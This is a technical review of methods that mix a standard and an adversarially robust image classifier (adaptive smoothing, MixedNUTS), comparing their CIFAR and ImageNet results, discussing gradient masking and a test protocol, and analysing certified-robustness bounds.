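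Bai and colleagues reply that their network uses features from both base models and, more importantly, that they train it on stronger and more varied attacks. For the most demanding version, they generate training images with the two Auto-PGD attacks from AutoAttack, leaving out FAB and Square to save time. They randomly vary the attack radius and number of steps. They also add a randomly weighted term to the attack's objective to push α down, so the training images include attacks on the mixing network itself. They concede that no training set can cover every attack and that nobody knows how much variety is enough.

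They add that the method does not depend too heavily on the mixing network, because a constant weight works fairly well. The limits on α strengthen this argument. With a lower limit of 0.84, even an attacker who fully controls the mixing network cannot overturn the robust classifier's answer if its margin stays above 0.190.

Bai and colleagues also cite OODRobustBench (Li and colleagues, 2023), a test of robustness to attacks unlike those used in training. They say the mixed classifier was more robust in this test than its robust classifier alone. This counts against the strongest version of the objection, that a trained detector is useless against anything unfamiliar.

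### Results by training attack

To measure how much the training attacks matter, Bai and colleagues trained three mixing networks for each of two pairs of models and tested each network with four attacks. In gray-box PGD, the attacker has the gradients of both base classifiers but not those of the mixing network. In white-box PGD and AutoAttack, the attacker has all the gradients. In the adaptive version of AutoAttack, the attacker also tries to lower α.

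The CIFAR-100 pair consists of the ResNet-152 with 91.38% clean accuracy and a robust WideResNet-70-16. The robust model alone has an accuracy of 69.17% on clean data, 40.86% under 20-step PGD and 36.98% under AutoAttack.

| Training attack, CIFAR-100 | Clean | Gray-box PGD | White-box PGD | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray-box PGD | 83.99% | 40.04% | 30.59% | 23.54% | 23.78% |
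| White-box PGD | 83.96% | 39.80% | 34.48% | 26.37% | 26.17% |
| Auto-PGD | 80.90% | 39.26% | 38.92% | 32.94% | 32.80% |

With the first network, the mixture is almost as robust as the robust classifier against the attack used in training, and almost 15 points more accurate on clean images. But robust accuracy drops by more than 9 points when the attacker can use the mixing network's gradients, and AutoAttack lowers it to 23.54%. Carlini and Wagner described this weakness.

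Training on Auto-PGD recovers much of the loss, raising accuracy under AutoAttack by 9.4 points but lowering clean accuracy by 3.1 points. Compared with the robust classifier alone, this mixture makes 1,173 fewer mistakes on 10,000 clean images but classifies 404 fewer images correctly under AutoAttack.

The adaptive attack hardly changes the scores. For the network trained on gray-box PGD, accuracy is slightly higher under the adaptive attack than under ordinary AutoAttack, so the ordinary attack must succeed on some images where the adaptive one fails. Counting only the images classified correctly under both attacks would give a somewhat lower, more conservative figure.

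The CIFAR-10 pair combines a standard ResNet-18 with a robust TRADES WideResNet-34-10. The robust model's accuracy is 84.92% on clean data, 57.16% under PGD and 53.09% under AutoAttack.

| Training attack, CIFAR-10 | Clean | Gray-box PGD | White-box PGD | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray-box PGD | 92.05% | 57.22% | 56.63% | 40.04% | 39.85% |
| White-box PGD | 92.07% | 57.25% | 57.09% | 40.02% | 39.70% |
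| Auto-PGD | 91.51% | 56.30% | 56.29% | 42.78% | 42.66% |

Two of these mixtures match the robust classifier under the PGD attack used in their training but are about 13 points less accurate than it under AutoAttack, a loss that testing only with PGD would miss. Training on Auto-PGD helps much less here than on CIFAR-100, raising accuracy under AutoAttack by only 2.7 points. The resulting mixture makes 659 fewer mistakes than the TRADES network on clean images but classifies 1,031 fewer images correctly under AutoAttack.

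This gap between the two attacks also limits the comparison of losses, which used the same TRADES network and both trained and tested the mixing networks with white-box PGD. In the table above, AutoAttack takes 17 points off the score of such a mixture. A mixture with a constant weight might lose less, because it has no mixing network to attack. The lead of two to three points over a constant weight may therefore shrink or disappear under AutoAttack.

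### Results with the strongest models

Bai and colleagues then built larger mixtures from the best models available at the time, again using ResNet-152s as the standard classifiers. Each cell shows clean accuracy, followed by accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Dataset | Robust classifier alone | Adaptive smoothing | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.25% / 70.69% | 95.23% / 68.06% | +1.98 / −2.63 |
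| CIFAR-100, strongest robust model | 75.22% / 42.67% | 85.21% / 38.72% | +9.99 / −3.95 |
| CIFAR-100, older robust model | 69.17% / 36.98% | 80.18% / 35.15% | +11.01 / −1.83 |

On CIFAR-10, the number of clean mistakes falls by 29%, but the robust classifier made so few mistakes that clean accuracy rises by only two points. CIFAR-100 leaves more room for improvement. When Bai and colleagues submitted the paper, the mixture with 85.21% clean accuracy was ten points more accurate on clean images than any CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench, and only the robust classifier used in the mixture was more robust.

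Bai and colleagues describe both CIFAR-100 mixtures as losing four points of robust accuracy, but the one with the older robust model loses less than two. It uses the same two base models as the earlier CIFAR-100 experiment, where the best network reached 80.90% clean and 32.94% robust accuracy. The final version is 2.2 points more robust than that network and only 0.7 points less accurate on clean images. The narrow range of α probably explains part of this improvement. They also rescaled the base classifiers' outputs to make the standard classifier more confident and the robust one less confident, and they do not report how much each change contributed.

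### Comparison with MixedNUTS

Bai and colleagues later applied MixedNUTS to the CIFAR-100 pair with the strongest robust model, which allows a direct comparison.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Robust classifier alone | 75.22% | 42.67% |
| Fixed mixing, no transformation | 78.93% | 40.13% |
| MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| Adaptive smoothing | 85.21% | 38.72% |
| Standard classifier alone | 91.38% | 0% |

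Adaptive smoothing classifies 213 more clean images correctly than MixedNUTS, but 308 fewer attacked ones. Its robust accuracy is 3.95 points lower than the robust classifier's, a drop about four and a half times as large as that of MixedNUTS.

If every correct answer counts equally, the best choice depends on the share of inputs that attackers alter. Based on the scores in the table, the standard classifier alone gives the most correct answers when this share is below 14%, adaptive smoothing between 14% and 41%, MixedNUTS between 41% and 90%, and the robust classifier alone above 90%. Few services face attacks on more than a small fraction of their inputs, so anyone who uses a mixture presumably considers a mistake under attack much worse than an ordinary one. The more serious mistakes under attack are, the stronger the case for MixedNUTS over adaptive smoothing.

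A MixedNUTS user can also move towards higher clean accuracy by lowering β, the share of robust accuracy to keep. The version fitted on 100 images happened to reach 85.1% clean and 39.5% robust accuracy, about the same as adaptive smoothing. A difference of less than a point between separate evaluations means little, so the trained network seems to have no clear advantage on this pair of classifiers.

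On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS and adaptive smoothing have nearly the same clean accuracy, but MixedNUTS has higher robust accuracy (69.71% versus 68.06%). Its robust base model was only 0.38 points more robust than the one used for adaptive smoothing, so most of the difference comes from the method. The adaptive smoothing experiments did not include ImageNet.

### When the extra network is worth training

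Training the mixing network takes a lot of compute because the program has to attack each batch of images through both base classifiers and the mixing network. The strongest version uses 75-step Auto-PGD attacks. The user also needs access to the internal features of both models, which rules out closed models that return only labels or probabilities.

Bai and colleagues list the ease of replacing base classifiers as an advantage of adaptive smoothing. This holds for the averaging formula, but the mixing network learns from the features of two particular models, so the user will probably have to retrain it if either one changes. With MixedNUTS, the user can replace the standard classifier and keep the same fitted numbers.

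MixedNUTS is therefore the better method to try first. A mixing network makes more sense when the robust classifier's margins on its correct answers under attack overlap heavily with those on its clean mistakes. MixedNUTS relies on those margins to separate the two groups, while the mixing network can use other signs of an attack in the features. This advantage follows from how the methods work, but an experiment still needs to confirm it. The user would also have to test the network against attacks not used in its training, since the CIFAR-10 results show how much accuracy can drop under a stronger attack.

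MixedNUTS is a later replacement for the mixing network, and two of its four authors, Bai and Sojoudi, also worked on adaptive smoothing. Bai and colleagues write that the two methods are compatible and that adding the network to MixedNUTS would improve the results further, but they give no figures for the combination. The network would have to set the weight very precisely. On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS uses an α of 0.999, and lowering it to 0.96, the bottom of the range used in adaptive smoothing, would raise the required margin from 0.001 to 0.042.

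## Testing whether the robustness is real

An attack on a classifier may fail because no harmful perturbation exists within the radius, or because gradient masking keeps the attacker from finding one. MixedNUTS needs careful testing because two of its steps flatten or remove gradients. When Bai and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-100 mixture without correcting for one of those steps, it appeared more robust than the robust classifier inside it.

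### Why test-time defences need special care

A test-time defence adds steps to the way a trained model classifies an image. Those steps can block an attacker's gradients without making the model more robust. Rounding, for example, has no useful derivative. If the defence solves an optimisation problem for every image, gradients can vanish or explode over the many iterations. Random noise forces the attacker to average over repeated runs, and some defences are so slow that few people can attack them thoroughly.

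Athalye and colleagues (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020) broke a number of published defences with adaptive attacks tuned to each one. Athalye and colleagues also introduced a now common way to attack defences that contain steps without a derivative. The attacker keeps the step when computing the prediction but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested nine defences that run an iterative procedure on each input. Some alter the image before a fixed model classifies it, and others adjust the model. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 (2/255 in the last row). Running time is relative to that of the underlying model.

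| Defence | Running time | Reported by its designers | Re-tested | Underlying model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF, a layer defined by a differential equation | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Image clean-up with added noise | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Image clean-up using extra images | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Image clean-up with a learned objective | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
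| Image clean-up with a hand-made objective | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Image clean-up with a generative model | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Image clean-up in a single gradient step | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Image clean-up with a self-supervised objective | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Correction of internal activations | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |

All nine original figures were too high, by 4.7 to 52.5 points. Four of the defences weakened a model that was already robust, and a fifth left its model's robustness unchanged. The other four added some robustness, but they started from models that had little or none, and the best of these defences reached only 33.7%.

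The original evaluation of SODEF overestimated its robustness. Its designers attacked the underlying TRADES network with AutoAttack and fed the resulting images to SODEF. But AutoAttack returns altered images only when it succeeds, so most of the images SODEF received were clean. On 1,000 images, this method gave SODEF a robust accuracy of 60.9%. Croce and colleagues instead used Auto-PGD to perturb every image as strongly as possible, and accuracy fell to 52.2%. Under ℓ2 attacks, the same change lowered it from 66.8% to 58.2%. Both corrected scores are below those of the TRADES network alone.

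The mixtures are easier to test than these nine defences. Fixed mixing and MixedNUTS run each base classifier once, use no randomness unless a base classifier does, and solve no optimisation problem at prediction time. Adaptive smoothing has an auxiliary network, as seven of the nine defences do, but that network is differentiable and runs only once. A mixture can still lose its gradients in a few places.

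### Where a mixture can hide its gradients

Fixed mixing avoids the problem of a second softmax by returning the logarithms of its probabilities. Returning the probabilities themselves would give an attack program much weaker gradients. If two classes have logits 20 apart, slightly raising the lower logit narrows the gap between the probabilities only about four billionths as fast as the gap between the logits. Rounding errors can be larger than gradients that small.

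In MixedNUTS, the standard classifier's one-hot vote causes a more serious problem. The vote changes only when the predicted label changes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker who follows the mixture's exact gradient therefore gets no information about how to fool the standard classifier, and in effect attacks only the robust one. As the experiment with different values of α showed, such perturbations hardly affect the standard classifier, so its correct vote can keep the mixture's prediction correct on images where a better attack would have fooled both models.

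Bai and colleagues describe the missing gradient as a practical advantage because it makes the mixture harder to attack. The advantage is small against an informed attacker, because anyone with a copy of the standard classifier can use its ordinary probabilities, which have gradients and lead to the same labels.

The logit transformation flattens gradients too, because GELU pushes low logits towards zero and the exponent shrinks them further. With the values fitted for CIFAR-10, a small change in a normalised logit of 3 becomes about 138 times as large in the transformed logit. The factor is only about 0.06 at a normalised logit of 1.37 and about −0.003 at −1/3, where the minus sign means that raising the original logit lowers the transformed one. An attacker trying to promote a low-ranked wrong class would therefore get a very weak gradient that points the wrong way.

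Extreme confidence also makes the mixture harder to attack. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example with one clearly preferred class, the transformation raised that class's probability to within 10⁻²⁴ of 1. If the class is correct and the standard classifier agrees, the mixture's cross-entropy loss is also around 10⁻²⁴, which usually rounds to zero in single precision. An attack that tries to raise the loss then has almost no gradient to follow. With normalised but otherwise untransformed logits, the robust classifier's loss on the same image is about 0.28, which gives the attack a usable gradient.

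### Restoring the gradients

Bai and colleagues attacked MixedNUTS using a differentiable stand-in, a second mixture built from the same two networks. The stand-in uses the standard classifier's ordinary probabilities instead of its one-hot output. For the robust classifier, it blends 90% original probabilities with 10% transformed ones. The original probabilities give the attacker usable gradients, and the transformed ones keep some information about the transformation.

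The stand-in also needs its own mixing weight. With the weight of 0.999 that MixedNUTS uses on CIFAR-10, the standard classifier would have almost no influence, because most of the robust classifier's probabilities in the stand-in are untransformed. Bai and colleagues therefore fitted a separate weight with their usual algorithm, keeping only the normalisation part of the transformation.

In the transfer-based attack, Auto-PGD and FAB take their objective and its gradient from the stand-in, while the program checks the perturbed images against the real mixture. Square needs no gradients and attacks the real mixture throughout. Because the program has access to the outputs of both models, it can keep perturbing an image until the real mixture misclassifies it, which avoids the mistake in the original SODEF evaluation.

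The direct gradient bypass combines both mixtures into one model that takes its outputs from MixedNUTS and its gradients from the stand-in. It adds the difference between the two outputs to the stand-in's output but blocks the gradient of that difference. If the stand-in's score for a class is 2 and the MixedNUTS score is 5, the combined model returns 2 + (5 − 2) = 5, and only the first 2 contributes to the gradient. This is similar to the repair that Athalye and colleagues introduced. Because the combined model has a single output, it works with unmodified attack programs. Bai and colleagues used this version for their RobustBench submission.

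The transfer-based attack computes its objective from the stand-in's outputs, while the direct bypass uses the real mixture's. When the real mixture gives the right class a probability close to 1, its cross-entropy loss is nearly zero, and the gradient of the loss starts out nearly zero too. A smooth path through the stand-in cannot fully make up for that, which may be why the direct bypass was slightly weaker.

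### What the correction changed

To measure how much vulnerability the logit transformation was hiding, Bai and colleagues repeated the transfer-based attack on CIFAR-100 using only transformed probabilities from the robust classifier, so the gradients had to pass through the whole transformation. Measured robust accuracy was 42.97%, compared with 41.80% when most of the gradient bypassed the transformation. Square also succeeded on 12 images where the gradient-based attacks had failed, compared with none when the bypass was in place.

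The uncorrected score is higher than the robust classifier's own 42.67%. There is little reason to expect the standard classifier to add robustness, since its robust accuracy is 0%, although it could, because an attacker has to fool both models on images where the robust one is unsure. Mixing seemed to raise robust accuracy by 0.30 points under the weaker attack, but under the stronger attack it lowers robust accuracy by 0.87 points.

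This comparison covers only the logit transformation, because the stand-in used the standard classifier's ordinary probabilities in both runs. Bai and colleagues give no corresponding figure for an attack on the exact one-hot vote. Such an attack would probably also overstate robustness, perhaps by more, because the vote provides no gradient.

According to Bai and colleagues, AutoAttack checks for masking by marking a result as "potentially unreliable" if Square lowers accuracy by at least 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. The run without the bypass would probably have passed this check, even though it overstated robust accuracy by 1.17 points. The evaluation commands that Bai and colleagues released use all 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images, and if this run did too, the 12 images amount to 0.12 points, which is below the threshold.

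This weakens one of the arguments for adaptive smoothing. Bai and colleagues conclude that the gradient-based attacks were sufficient because AutoAttack did not raise the warning for their strongest adaptive smoothing models. The danger is smaller for those models because they have no one-hot vote or logit transformation. But Bai and colleagues rescaled the outputs to make the standard classifier more confident, which also shrinks its gradients on clean images. It would be useful to test these mixtures with a stand-in that omits the rescaling as well.

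Square found no further images with the bypass in place, but this is only moderately reassuring. Without the bypass, the gradient-based attacks missed about 129 images on which the corrected attack succeeded, and Square found 12 of them, or 9%. If Square had the same chance of finding each remaining hidden failure, it would still miss all of them about one time in twenty if there were 30. The robustness could therefore still be overestimated by around 0.3 points, or more if the remaining failures are harder to find.

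The robust classifier alone can also be checked for masking, because the transformation almost never changes its label and so should leave its true robust accuracy the same. On 1,000 attacked CIFAR-100 images, measured accuracy was 43.0% with the original logits, 42.9% after normalisation and 43.3% after the full transformation. The final rise of four images suggests slight masking, but is weak evidence. All three versions scored 57.5% on ImageNet. They also all scored 71.4% on CIFAR-10, so the steep and flat regions of the CIFAR-10 transformation did not noticeably hinder this attack. One likely reason is that one of the Auto-PGD attacks uses a ratio of logit differences, which does not shrink when the model becomes more confident.

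For the complete mixtures, Bai and colleagues compared the two ways of using the stand-in.

| Dataset | Transfer-based attack | Direct gradient bypass | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 69.71% | 70.08% | 0.37 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.80% | 41.91% | 0.11 points |
| ImageNet | 58.50% | 58.62% | 0.12 points |

The largest difference is 37 images out of 10,000, so it hardly matters whether the attack takes its objective from the stand-in or the real mixture. But both methods take their gradients from the same stand-in, so a weakness in it could inflate both scores. Bai and colleagues also kept the blend at nine parts to one throughout, and another blend might work better on some images. A stronger test would use a stand-in that someone else designed.

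### Evidence from outside the group

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) provides a partial safeguard by inviting outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially when AutoAttack warns that its result may overestimate robustness. AutoAttack gave this warning for the SODEF model that lost seven points to an adaptive attack.

RobustBench excludes models whose gradients are zero, models with random outputs, and models that run an optimisation for each input. Mixtures of ordinary neural networks have no random outputs and run no such optimisation. The one-hot vote in MixedNUTS has a zero gradient, but the direct bypass replaces this with the stand-in's gradient. AutoAttack can therefore test the submitted model properly, but only through gradients that the defence's designers supplied. The direct bypass is slightly weaker than the transfer-based attack, so AutoAttack scores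 for the submitted models should be slightly higher than the main results in the MixedNUTS paper.

Other researchers could build their own stand-in to replace those gradients and attack the same mixtures without training anything. Bai and colleagues have released their code and the standard classifiers, and RobustBench provides the robust classifiers.

Bai and colleagues also cite OODRobustBench in defence of the mixing network. Li and colleagues, who built the benchmark, tested an adaptive smoothing mixture while the adaptive smoothing paper was under review. Bai and colleagues report that the mixture did better than its robust classifier alone, both on clean images and under unfamiliar attacks, and that no other model in the comparison was more robust to those attacks.

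This is encouraging because the testers did not design the defence, but Bai and colleagues give no figures, and a mixture can score higher than its robust classifier for several reasons. If an unfamiliar attack is weak, the model will still classify most of the images it got right when clean, so higher clean accuracy directly raises the score. The standard classifier may also handle some kinds of change better. Masking could also raise the score if the attacks did not fully use the mixing network's gradients. Accuracy for each attack, alongside the clean accuracy of both models, would help to separate these explanations.

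Bai and colleagues tested their mixtures less thoroughly under norms other than ℓ∞. They ran AutoAttack with ℓ∞ perturbations but used 20-step PGD in their ℓ2 experiment with two ResNet-18s. The averaging formula and the margin condition hold for any norm. However, a larger radius narrows the robust classifier's margins, so a mixture fitted at 8/255 may lose robustness faster than its robust classifier does. A user who refits the weight for larger perturbations should also repeat the tests.

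### A test protocol

The following tests suit all three methods. Each run should use the same images, preferably ones not used to choose the mixing weight or fit the transformation.

1. Run AutoAttack on the robust classifier alone. Also run Auto-PGD on each base classifier and save a strongly perturbed version of every image, even where the attack fails.
2. For MixedNUTS, attack the transformed robust classifier alone.
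3. Attack the whole mixture through its exact gradients, then through a smooth stand-in. For adaptive smoothing, include the mixing network's gradients and an objective that pushes α down.
4. Feed the mixture the saved images from the first step.
5. Run Square on every image that the mixture still classifies correctly, allowing it more attempts than the default.
6. Repeat the strongest attack with more steps, new random starts and different stand-ins until accuracy stops falling.
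7. Increase the attack radius in stages up to 0.5 in the ℓ∞ norm, with pixel values between 0 and 1. At that radius, an attacker can turn every image the same grey, so robust accuracy cannot exceed the share of the most common class.

An image counts as correct only if the mixture classifies it correctly in every run at the chosen radius. Comparing the separate scores is also useful, because some patterns suggest that an attack has missed some of the mixture's errors.

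| Scores to compare | Sign of an overestimate |
|---|---|
| Robust classifier before and after the transformation | The transformed version scores higher although its labels are the same |
| Mixture and robust classifier | The mixture scores higher under attack, as in the 42.97% result |
| Attack on the whole mixture and attacks on one base classifier | Saved images fool the mixture where the attack on the whole mixture failed |
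| Gradient-based attacks and Square | Square succeeds on any further images, even if the loss is below 0.2 points |
| Short and long attacks | Accuracy is still falling at the largest number of steps |
| Small and large radii | Accuracy rises with the radius, or stays above the limit at 0.5 |

Small differences in robust accuracy need an image-by-image comparison. At a robust accuracy of about 42%, the standard error is 0.5 points with 10,000 images and 1.6 points with 1,000, so a gap of 0.3 points between two separate samples could easily be due to chance. If the images are the same, even one perturbation that fools the mixture where a supposedly stronger attack failed shows that the stronger attack missed an adversarial example.

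For fixed mixing and MixedNUTS, the margin condition gives a second estimate. The user attacks the robust classifier with its final transformation applied, looking for the smallest margin on each image, and counts the correct answers whose margins stay at or above (1−α)/α. This threshold is set for an attacker who can make the standard classifier give any answer, so the count is usually a cautious estimate of the mixture's robust accuracy, although a better attack might find smaller margins. If the attack on the mixture gives a much higher robust accuracy, the standard classifier may be resisting some perturbations, or the attack may be failing to exploit it. To investigate, the user can take the images where the two results disagree and attack them again through several different stand-ins.

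## Certifying the mixed classifier

Attack tests give only an upper limit on robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given radius changes the classifier's label for a particular image. Certified accuracy at a radius is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and certifies to at least that radius. It is a lower limit on robust accuracy at that radius under any attack.

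Bai and colleagues certify the mixture using a margin guarantee for the robust classifier h. The classifier is certified at an image with margin μ and radius r if its top class leads every other class by at least μ under every perturbation of size r or less. If μ is at least (1−α)/α, the mixture also predicts that class under all of these perturbations, whatever the standard classifier g outputs. Most certificates are too weak for this because they guarantee only that the top class does not change, which is a margin of zero.

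The proof does not depend on g, so the user can replace g without recomputing any certificate. But the proof covers only the label that h gives. All the clean accuracy that mixing adds is therefore uncertified, because it comes from images where g corrects h's mistakes.

### The Lipschitz radius

To prove that h keeps its margin, one needs a limit on how fast its probabilities can change. A function's Lipschitz constant L is such a limit: moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most L·r. Let p_y be the probability of h's top class on the unaltered image and p_i that of another class, with Lipschitz constants L_y and L_i. A perturbation of size r lowers the first by at most L_y·r and raises the second by at most L_i·r, so the lead is still at least

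$$p_y - p_i - (L_y + L_i)\,r$$

The mixture is safe as long as this is at least (1−α)/α. Solving for r, and taking the class that gives the smallest answer, yields the certified radius:

$$r = \min_{i \ne y} \frac{\alpha(p_y - p_i) + \alpha - 1}{\alpha(L_y + L_i)}$$

Suppose the lead is 0.9 and both constants are 0.5.

| Mixing weight α | Margin that h must keep | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
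| 0.526 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.667 | 0.233 |
| 0.70 | 0.429 | 0.471 |
| 0.80 | 0.250 | 0.650 |
| 0.90 | 0.111 | 0.789 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.900 |

At α = 1 the mixture is h, and the formula gives the usual Lipschitz radius for a single model. With a lead of 0.9, the formula gives no certificate unless α is above 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 0.526. A less confident prediction needs a larger α, and with a lead of 0.25 α must be above 0.8.

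A class other than the runner-up can limit the radius. Suppose h gives classes A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, with Lipschitz constants of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.7. At α = 0.8, the radius is 0.50 against B but only 0.35 against C, because C's probability can rise faster.

The formula works for any norm, provided that the constants use the same one.

### When the robust classifier uses randomized smoothing

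A classifier built by randomized smoothing has a known Lipschitz constant. In the version used here, h averages the probabilities that a network gives to many noisy copies of the image. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation τ, Bai and colleagues take the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of each averaged probability to be √(2/π)/τ, or about 0.80/τ. This is twice as large as necessary, because it is the exact limit for a score that ranges from −1 to 1, and a probability ranges only from 0 to 1.

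A second proof uses the fact that an averaged probability close to 1 cannot start to fall quickly. Let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. On that scale, an averaged probability changes by at most 1/τ per unit of distance. With i as the runner-up, Bai and colleagues obtain the radius

$$r = \frac{\tau}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha p_y) - \Phi^{-1}(\alpha p_i + 1 - \alpha)\Big)$$

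The proof multiplies p_y by α, replaces p_i with αp_i + 1 − α, and finds how far the input can move before the two new values could become equal. At that distance, p_y still exceeds p_i by at least (1−α)/α.

This radius is valid but smaller than it could be. The rescaled value for the top class can never exceed α, and the proof doesn't use this. One can instead apply the 1/τ limit to p_y and p_i themselves and look for the largest r that satisfies

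$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_y) - r/\tau\big) - \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_i) + r/\tau\big) \ge \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

The left side is the smallest lead that could remain after a perturbation of size r, so the margin condition applies. The radius r has no closed-form expression, but a computer can find it almost instantly. The table compares the three radii for p_y = 0.94, p_i = 0.04 and τ = 0.5.

| Mixing weight α | Lipschitz formula, constant 0.80/τ | Smoothing formula of Bai and colleagues | Direct calculation |
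|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The two smoothing methods give the same radius at α = 1, but their results diverge as α falls. At α = 0.8, the direct calculation nearly doubles the radius. Halving the Lipschitz constant would double every radius in the first column. The radius at α = 0.8 would then be 0.41, which is larger than the 0.35 from the smoothing formula.

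These are ℓ2 radii, so they can't be compared directly with the ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 in the attack tests. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, and changing every one by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74. Even the radius of 0.67 guarantees safety only against ℓ∞ changes of up to about 3/255.

### The certified-accuracy experiments

Bai and colleagues compared a single smoothed classifier on CIFAR-10 with a mixture of a smoothed robust classifier and a standard ResNet-152, which has a clean accuracy of 98.50%. As in MixedNUTS, they gave the standard classifier a one-hot output, which leaves the certificates unchanged. An earlier version used a ConvNeXt-T with a clean accuracy of 97.25% and led to the same conclusions.

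Bai and colleagues compared the mixture with a second smoothed model that used less noise than the mixture's own robust classifier. They chose α so that the mixture and the second model had the same clean accuracy, then compared certified accuracy at each ℓ2 radius. More noise extends the certified radii but lowers clean accuracy, which mixing in the standard classifier restores. Comparing the mixture with its own robust classifier would have been uninformative, because mixing can only shrink that model's certified radii.

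With the Lipschitz formula, the single model certified more images at small radii and the mixture certified more at large ones. Changing α and the noise level together moved the crossover radius without changing clean accuracy, so a user can tune the mixture for a particular radius. The best combinations certified images at considerably larger radii than the single model.

With the smoothing formula, both models had larger certified radii, but the single model certified more images than the mixture. Bai and colleagues attribute the mixture's disadvantage to the low confidence of smoothed classifiers, but part of it may come from the formula, which gives the full radius for the single model, where α is 1, but understates the mixture's. Recalculating the mixture's radii directly would require only the stored average probabilities and could narrow or reverse the gap.

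The favourable Lipschitz result is less useful than it looks for anyone who already has a smoothed model, because they would choose the stronger proof. Bai and colleagues use the smoothed model to represent robust classifiers with known Lipschitz constants. A network built to have a small Lipschitz constant may have different margins, so someone would have to repeat the comparison with such a network.

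Bai and colleagues estimated each average from 10,000 noisy copies and used the estimates directly in the formulas. A strict certificate has to allow for sampling error. By Hoeffding's inequality, an average of 10,000 probabilities has less than a one in 1,000 chance of exceeding the true value by more than 0.019. The user would therefore lower p_y and raise p_i by about 0.019 before calculating the radius. Mixing adds little computation, because the standard classifier needs only one network run on top of these 10,000.

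A smoothed model can also include an accurate classifier. Bai and colleagues mention variants of randomized smoothing that include a denoising diffusion model and certify much larger radii. The denoiser cleans each noisy copy before it reaches the classifier, so the classifier doesn't need to have been trained on noisy images. The certificate then covers the accurate classifier's own predictions on the denoised copies, whereas a mixture's certificate never covers the predictions of its standard classifier. The two approaches can be combined by using a smoothed model with a denoiser as the robust half of a mixture.

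### Adversarially trained models

The mixtures with the best attack scores use adversarially trained robust classifiers, which come without certificates. Bai and colleagues point to methods that compute upper bounds on a network's Lipschitz constants. Any valid bound would work in the formula, but bounds for large networks tend to be far above the true rates of change, which can make the certified radius zero.

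The proof only needs limits on how far the top class's probability can fall and how far each other class's probability can rise within the attack radius around one image, not a Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs. Bai and colleagues estimated these changes for a TRADES WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, using 20-step PGD to search for the largest change in each class separately. The average local Lipschitz constant was 3.986 for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, which corresponds to a change in probability of about 0.125.

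If no class probability on an image could change by more than 0.125, the top class's lead over any other could shrink by at most 0.25. At α = 0.85, h must keep a margin of 0.176, so a lead of at least 0.426 on the clean image would be safe. Bai and colleagues conclude that the certified bound is not small for robust models.

The estimate does not support such a strong conclusion. The figure of 0.125 is an average over ten classes, so the changes add up to about 1.25 per image. The top class could fall by 0.5 and its closest rival could rise by 0.5, which would erase any lead and leave 0.25 for the other eight classes. The figure is also an average over images, and on nearly a third of the test images AutoAttack makes the correct class lose its lead within this radius. PGD finds large changes but cannot rule out larger ones, so it cannot provide the upper limit that a certificate needs.

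The signs in the published formula are also worth checking before repeating the measurement. As printed, the formula measures how far the top class's score can rise, but the proof depends on how far it can fall. A more useful version would report, for each image, how far the top class's score falls and how far its strongest rival's score rises. That would still be an estimate, like the smallest margin found by attacking h.

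### A floor under a learned weight

In adaptive smoothing, the perturbation can change α as well as the two classifiers' outputs, so a certificate based on the clean image's α would be invalid. If the attacker can push α below 1/2, the margin condition gives no protection.

A lower limit on α solves this problem because a margin that is large enough at the limit is large enough at every weight the mixing network can return. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.9 and constants of 0.5, a clean image with a weight of 0.99 would seem to have a radius of 0.89. But if the network can return weights as low as 0.84, the valid radius is only 0.71.

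The lower limits in Bai and colleagues' adaptive smoothing models do not certify those models, because their robust classifiers are adversarially trained and have no proven margins.

A less conservative proof would bound how far α can fall within the radius around each image. This would require bounding the output of the mixing network, which takes features from the standard classifier as input. Those features can change sharply under small perturbations, so the bound would probably be too loose to help.

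### Certifying MixedNUTS

Bai and colleagues state that the certified results for fixed mixing also apply to MixedNUTS. The margin condition does apply, because it requires only that both models output probabilities, and the one-hot vector and the transformed probabilities both qualify. But a radius calculated for the original robust classifier does not carry over, because the transformation changes the margins, shrinking some below the threshold, and changes how fast an attack can reduce them.

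To use the Lipschitz formula, the user would have to recompute the leads and the constants from the transformed probabilities. The new constants could be very large, since the CIFAR-10 transformation amplifies small changes in high logits more than a hundredfold. Normalising also stretches nearly equal logits to a variance of 1, so a tiny change in the input can reverse their order and produce a completely different normalised vector. No useful constant can therefore hold for all inputs, and the proof would need local bounds around each image.

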